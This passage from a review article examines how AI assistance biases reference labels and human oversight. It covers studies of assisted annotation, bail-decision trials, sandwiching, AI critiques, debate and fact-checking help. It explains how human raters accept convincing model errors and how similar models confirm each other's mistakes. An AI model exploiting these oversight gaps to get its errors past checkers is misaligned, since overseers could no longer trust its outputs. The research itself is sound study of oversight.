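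Label errors unrelated to the AI distort these comparisons less. If a random 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the three groups score 66, 69 and 79 percent, so the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. But random errors can still badly distort an analysis of the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time and 3 percent of the labels are wrong at random. The AI then disagrees with the labels on 7.7 percent of cases, and in 37 percent of those disagreements the AI is right and the label is wrong. A reviewer who accepts the AI's correct answer in those cases is counted as over-reliant.

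### One set of knee X-rays, two sets of labels

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) scored the same human decisions against two reference standards. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged all 50 once with an AI and once without it, in random order, with a 28-day break between sessions. (Another 17 students missed the second session.) In the AI session, students recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and then gave a final answer.

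The X-rays came from a public collection that grades osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. Grade 0 means none, grade 1 is uncertain, and grades 2 to 4 mean it is present. The study used 50 images, 25 labeled grade 0 and 25 labeled grade 2 or higher. The AI had been trained on labels from the same collection, and the researchers chose images so that it would be right on 35 of the 50.

A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing the public labels, the AI's predictions or the students' answers, and met to settle their disagreements. They gave 23 of the 50 images grade 1, which left 27 with a clear answer. Five images went from grade 0 in the public labels to grade 2 or higher, and none went in the opposite direction.

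| Reference standard | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Independent panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The AI's benefit was also not significant when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted grade 1 as healthy (p = 0.84) or as diseased (p = 0.27).

These results resemble the invented table, but Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI and the public labels shared errors. The AI matched the public label on 61 percent of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 82 percent of the other 22 images.

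The gain on the 27 clear images was smaller mostly because the other 23 were left out. Even when scored by the public labels, the gain on those 27 was not significant (p = 0.087). The AI moved students toward the public labels mainly on the uncertain images, where the expert panel could not say whether those labels were right. After seeing the AI's answer on those images, students changed 116 answers to match the public label and 26 to contradict it, compared with 68 and 33 on the clear images.

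The panel is not clearly a better judge than the public labels. Before their discussion, the three readers had a kappa of only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on whether osteoarthritis was present. They also gave higher grades on average than the public labels, so they may simply have had a lower threshold for seeing disease. Baltay and colleagues claim only that their conclusions changed with the expert standard they used, and they do not say which of the two standards is correct.

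Even that claim needs care, because a significant result under one standard and a non-significant result under another do not prove that the two effects differ. On the clear images, the AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.45). That interval includes 1.23, the estimate from the public labels. The small gain on the clear images was also significant (p = 0.037) in another test, which compared each student's overall scores.

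The choice of labels also affected other findings. Students accepted a wrong AI answer in 15.6 percent of their AI-assisted judgments when scored against the public labels, and in 7.8 percent when scored against the panel's labels. About half of that fall came from dropping the uncertain images. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate by the public labels, but slightly more accurate, though not significantly, by the panel's. With 51 students, neither association is strong enough to use in choosing reviewers.

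### How assisted labels inflate the AI's score

People often produce a reference standard by correcting an AI's output, because this seems faster than labeling from scratch. If they accept some of its errors, that AI will score higher than its true accuracy when it is tested against those labels. In the middle column of the invented table, for example, an AI that is 80 percent accurate scores 90 percent.

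Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation in their experiment on labelling community conversations. Some participants worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text attributed to an AI, or as highlighted boxes on the form. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, another language model. The researchers treated the labels that a majority had chosen as the correct answers.

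They then scored each model with F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones:

| Model | Score against labels from unassisted people | Score against labels from people who saw the model's suggestions as text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both columns. On the label for excerpts about health education and support, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident in their work. Participants failed simple comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, so they were probably still reading.

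Checking one model against the other would not have exposed the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, Llama got 0.62, higher than either model's score against unassisted people. Both models may interpret a label in a way that most people don't.

Still, a higher score does not mean that the assisted labels are worse. With the suggestions, people may have noticed themes they would otherwise have missed, in which case 0.79 could be closer to the truth than 0.47. To find out, someone has to compare the two sets of labels without knowing which is which.

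Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had already made such a comparison with older software called parsers, which mark how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student marked the grammar from scratch and another corrected the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser. The correctors did not know whether a person or a parser had produced the markings.

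This gave three reference standards for the same sentences, which differed mainly in their starting point. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser found the right grammatical link:

| Reference standard | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a person's work | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

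The two parsers score equally well against the human-based labels, but each beats the other by three or four points when people made the labels by correcting its output. Each also scores higher on labels corrected from the other's output than on the human-based labels, because the two parsers make some of the same mistakes.

The fifth student then judged the versions without knowing their origin. Where the versions differed on a grammatical link, the judges preferred the human-based one 58 to 64 percent of the time, so the parsers' higher scores came from worse labels. The preference rose to 78 to 81 percent where a corrector had approved an answer that only one parser gave, and fell to 52 to 58 percent where both parsers had given the same answer.

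### When the corrections go back into the AI

Labels can also shape the next version of the AI. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, discuss language models that judge how relevant search results are. They use the term "rubber-stamp effect" for what happens when people approve such a model's labels without checking them critically. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz describes how this can feed on itself:

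1. An AI judge scores an output.
2. A person sees the score and corrects it if it seems wrong.
3. The developers add the corrected scores to the AI judge's instructions as examples to follow.
4. The AI judge scores the next outputs.

Any error that the person accepted in step 2 returns in step 3 as an example of good judgment.

This loop can still improve an AI for a while. If an AI is 80 percent accurate, reviewers correct half of its errors, and it then learns to reproduce the corrected labels exactly, its accuracy rises to 90 percent. But its accuracy measured against those labels is 100 percent, so the score gives no one a reason to look for the remaining errors, which reviewers have already missed once.

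Dietz and colleagues simulated an extreme case, in which the same AI both improves a product and grades it. They had an AI evaluator reorder the results of 60 search systems from a 2024 research competition. When the same evaluator scored the reordered results, twelve systems got more than 0.95 out of 1, but by human judgments they scored 0.68 to 0.72. The AI and the human judges disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18 percent of pairs, up from 8 percent before the reordering. The reordering did improve the results by human judgments, so the evaluator was useful for building search systems but was no longer a fair way to test them.

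### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known only if the person makes a particular decision. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. An ordinary accuracy rate can't be calculated in these cases, because the missing outcomes are not a random sample.

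Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found a partial solution in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature alone or require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of a new crime or a missed court date, and recommends one of the two options. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the PSA.

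The researchers counted a release as a mistake if the person was then arrested for a new crime. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have been arrested after a simple release, which nobody can observe. But because the cases were assigned at random, the share of people who would not have been arrested is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people was either released or required to pay bail, and the number released can be observed. If one group has ten fewer of them released than the other, it must have ten more who were required to pay bail unnecessarily.

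Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and arrested again (mistake) | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Released and not arrested again (correct) | 550 | 540 | −10 |
| Unnecessary cash bail (mistake) | Unknown | Unknown | +10 |
| All mistakes | Unknown | Unknown | 0 |

The score made this imaginary judge stricter but not more accurate. Researchers can establish this without knowing the judge's accuracy in either group. The same reasoning applies to Goldman's ratio when the formula recommends release. The ratio is unknown for both groups, but the missing totals cancel when researchers divide one group's ratio by the other's, so they can tell whether seeing the recommendation raised or lowered the ratio.

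The real results, from 1,891 cases of people arrested for the first time in the study, resembled the example. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when the judge had. Like the analysts who followed an agent's assigned lean, the judge was influenced, but here the researchers could also check accuracy, and they found no significant change in the rate of mistakes. These interim results cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

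No one in the trial let the formula decide alone, so the researchers could only bound its performance. When the formula recommended release and the judge required bail, they had to allow for every possible outcome. They could still show that the formula alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. In the group of cases where the judge did not see the formula's recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent and the judge required it in 25 percent.

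The method assumes that the score affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This would be false if, for example, the judge told people their scores and this changed their behaviour. The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's next decision. A judge who learned how the formula tends to score people might apply the same patterns in cases without a score, and the trial would then understate the formula's influence. The definition of a mistake is also debatable, because it depends only on what would happen after a release, not on whether bail would have prevented a crime.

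The small effect is consistent with *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that AI tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. The review also finds large gaps in what is known about how judges respond to AI advice.

### Tasks with no correct answer

Some tasks have no correct answer to record, so better labels would not help. People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is hostile or what an interview passage is mainly about. Accuracy and over-reliance are then undefined, but researchers can still measure how an AI changes people's answers.

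Suppose 100 people read a comment and call it friendly, neutral or hostile. Another 100 do the same after an AI has called it friendly:

| | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Chance that two people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62% |
| With AI | 80% | 15% | 5% | 34% |

The *shift in the distribution* is 30 points, because 30 of every 100 people would have to change their answer to turn the first row into the second. The last column measures the *variety* of the answers. Researchers can measure how *sensitive* people are to the AI's position by having the AI call the comment friendly for a random half of the people and hostile for the rest, as in the experiments with assigned leans.

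Each measure can miss what another detects. If an AI moves some people's judgments from friendly to hostile and an equal number from hostile to friendly, the distribution stays the same. An AI that gives different people different answers could influence everyone without reducing the variety of their judgments.

A shift in labels can change a study's conclusion even when every label is defensible. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the label for vaccination decisions based on data ranked last among three internal motives, but GPT-4's suggestions moved it into a tie for second. A health department that read the assisted results might put more effort into publishing statistics.

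Whether less variety is a loss depends on what caused the variety. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and an AI that reduces it is helpful. Some reflects real differences between people, which a study of offensive language may need to record. Asking the same people again after a few weeks, without AI, helps separate the two, because careless answers are less likely to repeat.

Even a careful expert will not repeat every judgment. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Language models that repeated the task did not show the same pattern of changes. Shvets suggests that if supposedly human labels are too stable, they may have come from a model. This check is interesting,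 but the evidence for it comes from only one expert so far.

### Why agreement between raters is not enough

When there is no correct answer to compare with, researchers often rely on agreement between raters, which is weak evidence if the raters have all seen the same AI output. The reviewers from the earlier example show how misleading it can be. Assume that the unassisted reviewers err independently of one another, and that the copying reviewers each reject a random 10 percent of the AI's answers:

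| | Unassisted | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one reviewer | 70% | 74% |
| How often two reviewers agree | 58% | 82% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 79% |

The copying reviewers agree far more, and each is slightly more accurate, but a majority vote of five is less accurate than among unassisted reviewers. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Five people who copy the same AI nearly always return its answer, so their vote is about as accurate as the AI. (Real unassisted reviewers would gain less from voting than these do, because they find some of the same questions hard.)

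This problem predates language models. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which people labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. They agreed with each other on 92.8 percent of words when working from scratch and on 96.5 percent when correcting the same program's output. Some of the increase may have come from fewer slips, but agreement alone cannot show how much.

To have labels corrected without this common influence, Berzak and colleagues used four people for every sentence. Two labeled it from scratch, and two others each corrected one of those versions. Agreement on the word labels rose from 94.8 to 95.7 percent. No one had seen a program's output, so the increase could not have come from copying it.

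### What better labels cost

The most direct remedy is a panel of experts who have not seen the AI's output. The knee study shows that such a panel takes up experts' time and that researchers must decide what to do when its members disagree. Baltay and colleagues recommend reporting how the panel was formed, how well its members agreed and how the researchers handled ambiguous cases. Repeating the analysis with several defensible sets of labels takes little extra work once the labels exist. A blinded panel can still share the AI's errors if its members learned from the same sources.

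Collecting labels before people see any AI output also prevents copying. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies speakers' attributes from text in several languages, annotators judged the text before seeing the model's output. An expert then reviewed the cases where the annotators and the model disagreed. This review caught some oversights, such as annotators' failure to connect the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" with vegetarians.

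But having an expert review only the cases where the AI and the annotators disagree favours the AI. On a yes-or-no label, an expert who overturns the annotator necessarily adopts the AI's answer, and no one checks the cases where both gave the same wrong answer. If the AI and the annotators agree on 85 of 100 cases and the expert decides the other 15 by coin toss, the AI's score rises from 85 to about 92. Giving the expert a random sample of the agreed cases as well, without marking which they are, would show roughly how many shared errors remain.

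Dietz warns that grading without any help is slow, and that people struggle to sum up a long answer in one number and may change their criteria as they go. Dietz instead proposes having experts decide what information a good answer must contain, then having an AI search for it in each answer. This uses the experts' time well and keeps them from seeing the AI's scores. The AI is still part of the measurement, so someone has to check a sample of its matches by hand.

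A project that can afford only assisted labels can at least estimate how much they inflate the AI's score. Dietz and colleagues suggest comparing results from fully manual labels with results from AI labels that people have verified. For example, a team with 2,000 assisted labels could have new people label a random 200 of the cases from scratch, then score the AI against both sets of labels for those 200. Dietz and colleagues also suggest inserting deliberately wrong labels to test whether people are still checking. Berzak and colleagues propose having people correct labels on which several programs agree and do the rest from scratch. They did not test this, but they expected quality close to that of fully human work, because judges only slightly preferred the human-based version where both parsers agreed. This approach may be riskier with language models, whose errors overlap more as they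 become more capable.

For some tasks, researchers can check judgments against a later outcome. A biopsy can settle what a scan showed, and months of use can reveal a bug that a code reviewer missed. These outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion of the AI, but they arrive late, perhaps after a newer model has replaced the one in the study. They can also be missing for some cases. Doctors mostly order biopsies when a scan looks suspicious, so a patient whose cancer both the AI and the doctor missed may be recorded as healthy. Following up a random sample of the patients whom both considered healthy would find some of these cases, but it would also mean extra tests for many healthy people.

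## Evidence from people who check AI systems with AI help

Reliable labels are hardest to get when people must judge work that is beyond their ability. Companies that train language models often pay people to rate the models' answers, then adjust the models to earn higher ratings. If raters accept a convincing mistake, the training rewards the model for making it. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot fully judge alone, usually by giving them help from AI. This help works as a check only if it makes people better at telling the model's wrong answers from its right ones, and not if it just makes them accept or reject more answers of both kinds.

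### Non-experts with a model, experts with the answers

To study this, researchers need tasks whose answers the participants can't judge but someone else can. In *sandwiching*, non-experts try to answer hard questions with a model's help, while experts know the correct answers but don't help. The non-experts stand in for people who may one day supervise a model that knows more than any expert.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which people chatted with a language model about questions from two tests. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and QuALITY asks about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. On both tests, people with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. The instructions suggested asking the model for arguments on each side and having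 it criticise its own replies, and the researchers thought this questioning contributed to the result.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, analysed the transcripts and found a pattern on MMLU that suggests another explanation. People who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who ended up with a wrong one had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Hard questions may have led to longer conversations, so this does not prove that questioning the model was useless. But people could have got much of the gain by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. On QuALITY, few people could know the answer, so this would not have worked, and conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy.

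Suppose someone knows the answer to 20 percent of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right 75 percent of the time on both kinds of question, the person will be right on 20 + 0.8 × 75, or 80 percent. The person adds information by catching a fifth of the model's errors. But a better model may correctly answer every question the person knows, and then the gain disappears.

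### Two experiments with simple help

Recchia and colleagues then used questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right. Participants recorded a first answer, chatted with the model and answered again. Before the chat, a random half of them read two arguments that the model had written, one for each possible answer.

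| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after chatting with the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

The model helped people a great deal, but they would have done at least as well by accepting all of its answers. Still, they were not just echoing it, since they were right on 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong, or 38 percent. Given their overall accuracy of 71 percent, they must have agreed with about 82 percent of the model's right answers, compared with 62 percent of its wrong ones, an agreement ratio of 1.3. When a participant agreed with the model, the chance that its answer was right was 80 percent, up from 75 percent overall.

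Some of this information came from the model's inconsistency. In 20 of the 72 cases, it supported the correct answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers prepared the questions. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

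Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on those it got right. People therefore seem to have become better at detecting the model's errors, not just more sceptical of it, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis in which each person saw only one question the model got wrong. The gain in overall accuracy was not significant.

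The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each:

1. They recorded how likely each answer was to be correct.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasons, knowing that it was usually but not always right.
3. A random half also read a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.
4. They recorded new probabilities.
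5. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI.
6. They recorded final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. Participants with the research list were right on 73 percent, and those without it on 74 percent. Ten other people, who were not randomly assigned, used only web searches and also averaged 73 percent. Their scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent, so the group is too small to show how GPT-4's answers affected accuracy. The research list may not have helped because its suggestions were poor. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged only 39 percent of the list's suggestions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

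Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the later part of the experiment, which paid $15 for each correct answer as a bonus. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct.

Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up an apparent contradiction for 30 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Someone who starts out 75 percent confident in an answer should become 80 percent confident after finding no contradiction, and 33 percent confident after finding one. Even with correct reasoning, this person will become more confident in most of the wrong answers. But their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 66 percent.

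In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. This explanation is plausible, and the participants' notes support it. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and the online material about them may have misled people regardless of what they had read first. Testing this would require randomly assigning some people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers.

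### The rule an assisted checker has to beat

Recchia and colleagues propose that researchers compare any form of help with *simple deference*, the rule "always accept the model's answer". Other fields also use this AI-alone benchmark, but here the model is under review, and the rule takes no effort and catches none of the model's errors. If assisted checkers are less accurate than the rule, replacing the model's answers with their verdicts adds more mistakes than it removes.

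Many experiments have the model argue for a wrong answer half the time, which makes simple deference to the model too easy to beat. Deference then scores 50 percent, far below what it would score with a model that people actually use. When they published *Confirmation Bias* at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by just consulting a leading model that gave its own preferred answer.

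The 192 people failed this test but still added information. A checker may pass only because they know a few things the model doesn't.

### Critiques written by AI

A critique points out possible faults and leaves the person to judge them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including some that other people had planted to mislead them.

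Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same kind of code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete. On naturally occurring bugs, judges who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors 63 percent of the time.

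With CriticGPT's help, contractors wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they improved on the AI's review mainly by removing its false alarms. Counting false alarms was essential because every program contained a known bug, and a reviewer who flagged everything would have caught them all.

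In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct assessments, an agreement ratio of 1.6. The experts could tell errors from correct assessments to some degree, but they missed more than half of the errors.

### Debate between models

In a *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The method relies on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. People cannot become more accurate just by trusting the AI more, because it argues for both answers.

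Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people, using little-known developments in science and technology. In one part, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In another, people consulted a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, that argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was true.

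| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). When an adviser is wrong half the time, accuracy near 50 percent means that people echoed it, agreeing about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

The evidence that debate is better than a single adviser is weaker than the table suggests. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its members would probably have improved by guessing again. With about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. Five commercial models given the same choices directly, with no debate, were right 85 to 93 percent of the time, so people who copied any of them would have done far better than people who read a debate. This comparison is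 a little unfair, because debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust a model's direct answer, but it shows that the human judges were far from adding anything to the models' own answers.

Carro and colleagues describe mixed results in earlier trials. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently improve on letting judges answer directly. The number of judges may matter too. When they combined the answers of several people who had read debates, giving more weight to confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

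### Help with checking facts

The clearest evidence on what kind of help to give comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, while individuals working alone were right on 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of the people was right 71.3 percent.

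The researchers then compared ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are some of the results on the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
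| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing people only the evidence improved detection and raised the agreement ratio from 1.9 to 2.2, because people accepted more of the AI's right verdicts and no more of its wrong ones. When the AI's reasoning and verdict were added, people accepted more of both its right and its wrong verdicts, so their overall accuracy was about the same as without help. Showing people two full analyses that argued for opposite verdicts made no clear difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

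In this work, dividing the sentences between the AI and people was also more accurate than simply deferring to the AI. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of people with the evidence decided the other 280. Together they were right on 91.3 percent of all the sentences, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 89.3 percent when the people had no help. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the figures are probably a little too high.

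The two points that the evidence seemed to add are less certain, because the people without help had worked in an earlier round and many of those with evidence may have had more practice. In a later round, the accuracy of individuals without help rose to 82.7 percent. Evidence then gave no significant benefit, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate than they were alone. A company that tested its assistant only on new raters could easily keep using it after it began to reduce accuracy.

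Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied a wider range of checking tasks, including spotting a model's lies and recognising unsafe plans. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer among three people as the verdict. In one form of help, Claude Sonnet listed up to three possible answers, each with a reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

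| | Overall accuracy | When that model was wrong | When that model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, split by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| List of answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| No help, split by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. In this setting, the help mostly made people more likely to call a plan safe, whether or not it was. Their accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's list and to 84.9 percent with Gemini's questions, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

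Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. Even so, in a set of tests about lying, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 percent of the time when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. People did this poorly even when they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, perhaps because the same wrong answer appealed to them too.

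### When the assistant makes the same mistakes

A reviewer's assistant may be the model under review or one closely related to it. It will then tend to miss or defend the errors the reviewer most needs to know about. CriticGPT, for example, started from the same trained model as the versions of ChatGPT in the study. The tests could not fully reveal any kinds of error that CriticGPT and ChatGPT both tend to miss, because people had either inserted the bugs themselves or already caught them.

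Goel and colleagues, whose measure of overlapping mistakes came up earlier, designed it for this problem. It is called CAPA, and it compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so if their errors were independent. On multiple-choice questions:

Observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over all options, of (model 1's probability × model 2's probability)

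Chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. CAPA combines observed agreement and chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's kappa. Suppose both models always answer with certainty and are right on 70 percent of questions with four options. They would agree by chance on 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 52 percent, of the questions. If they actually agree on 76 percent, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

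Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after they accounted for better models deserving higher marks. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Among 130 models, more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

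These results are correlations from models that are now old, but they suggest that reviewers who get a second opinion from a model similar to the one under review will too often have wrong answers confirmed.

An assistant from another company may still share the errors of the AI system being checked. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a large Qwen model overlapped more with those of Google's Gemma (error consistency 0.78) than with those of a smaller Qwen model (0.52). Qwen and Gemma gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, but only about 0.41 between either model's errors and those of unassisted people, so an unassisted person was a more independent check on either model than the other model was.

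Even when a different assistant makes different mistakes, the benefit can be small. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and under another way of reading the models' verdicts it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. In Ghanem's formula for errors that escape two checks, a lower correlation shrinks only the covariance and leaves the product of the two error rates unchanged, which explains why the benefit can be small.

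If each model errs on 20 percent of false claims, both would err on 4 percent if their errors were independent. Correlation between their errors adds 16 percentage points times the correlation coefficient. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 therefore reduces shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent of false claims. If the less correlated assistant errs on 26 percent of false claims, however, shared errors return to 9.8 percent.

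### A comparison that seems to be missing

None of these results shows how an assistant's similarity to the reviewed model affects a human reviewer. To find out, researchers could randomly give the same reviewers help from a similar model on some cases and from a dissimilar model on others, and have them review a third set without help. The two assistants would need to be equally accurate and give the same kind of help. Researchers should measure similarity beforehand on separate questions rather than infer it from which company made the model. The reviewed model should make the errors itself, because a similar assistant may not share errors that researchers plant.

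Suppose the reviewed model makes 100 mistakes. The similar assistant endorses 60 of them, the dissimilar one endorses 30, and each flags the rest. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the mistakes their assistant flags and 20 percent of those it endorses, they will catch 40 with the similar assistant and 55 with the dissimilar one. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting this gap takes about 170 independent verdicts on wrong answers with each assistant. The researchers would also have to count the right answers that reviewers reject, in case the dissimilar assistant simply objects to more answers, right or wrong.

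No one seems to have published this experiment with human reviewers. Shi and colleagues used two assistants from different companies, but each gave a different kind of help, so their results cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) comes closer but uses AI reviewers. The best reviewer from a different model found 58 percent of factual errors, compared with 48 percent for a review without a second model. On code, a different model found slightly more errors (40 percent instead of 37), but only 36 percent of its objections were valid, compared with 47 percent without a second model. A human reviewer would have to sort through those extra false alarms, and nobody has measured how well people do it.
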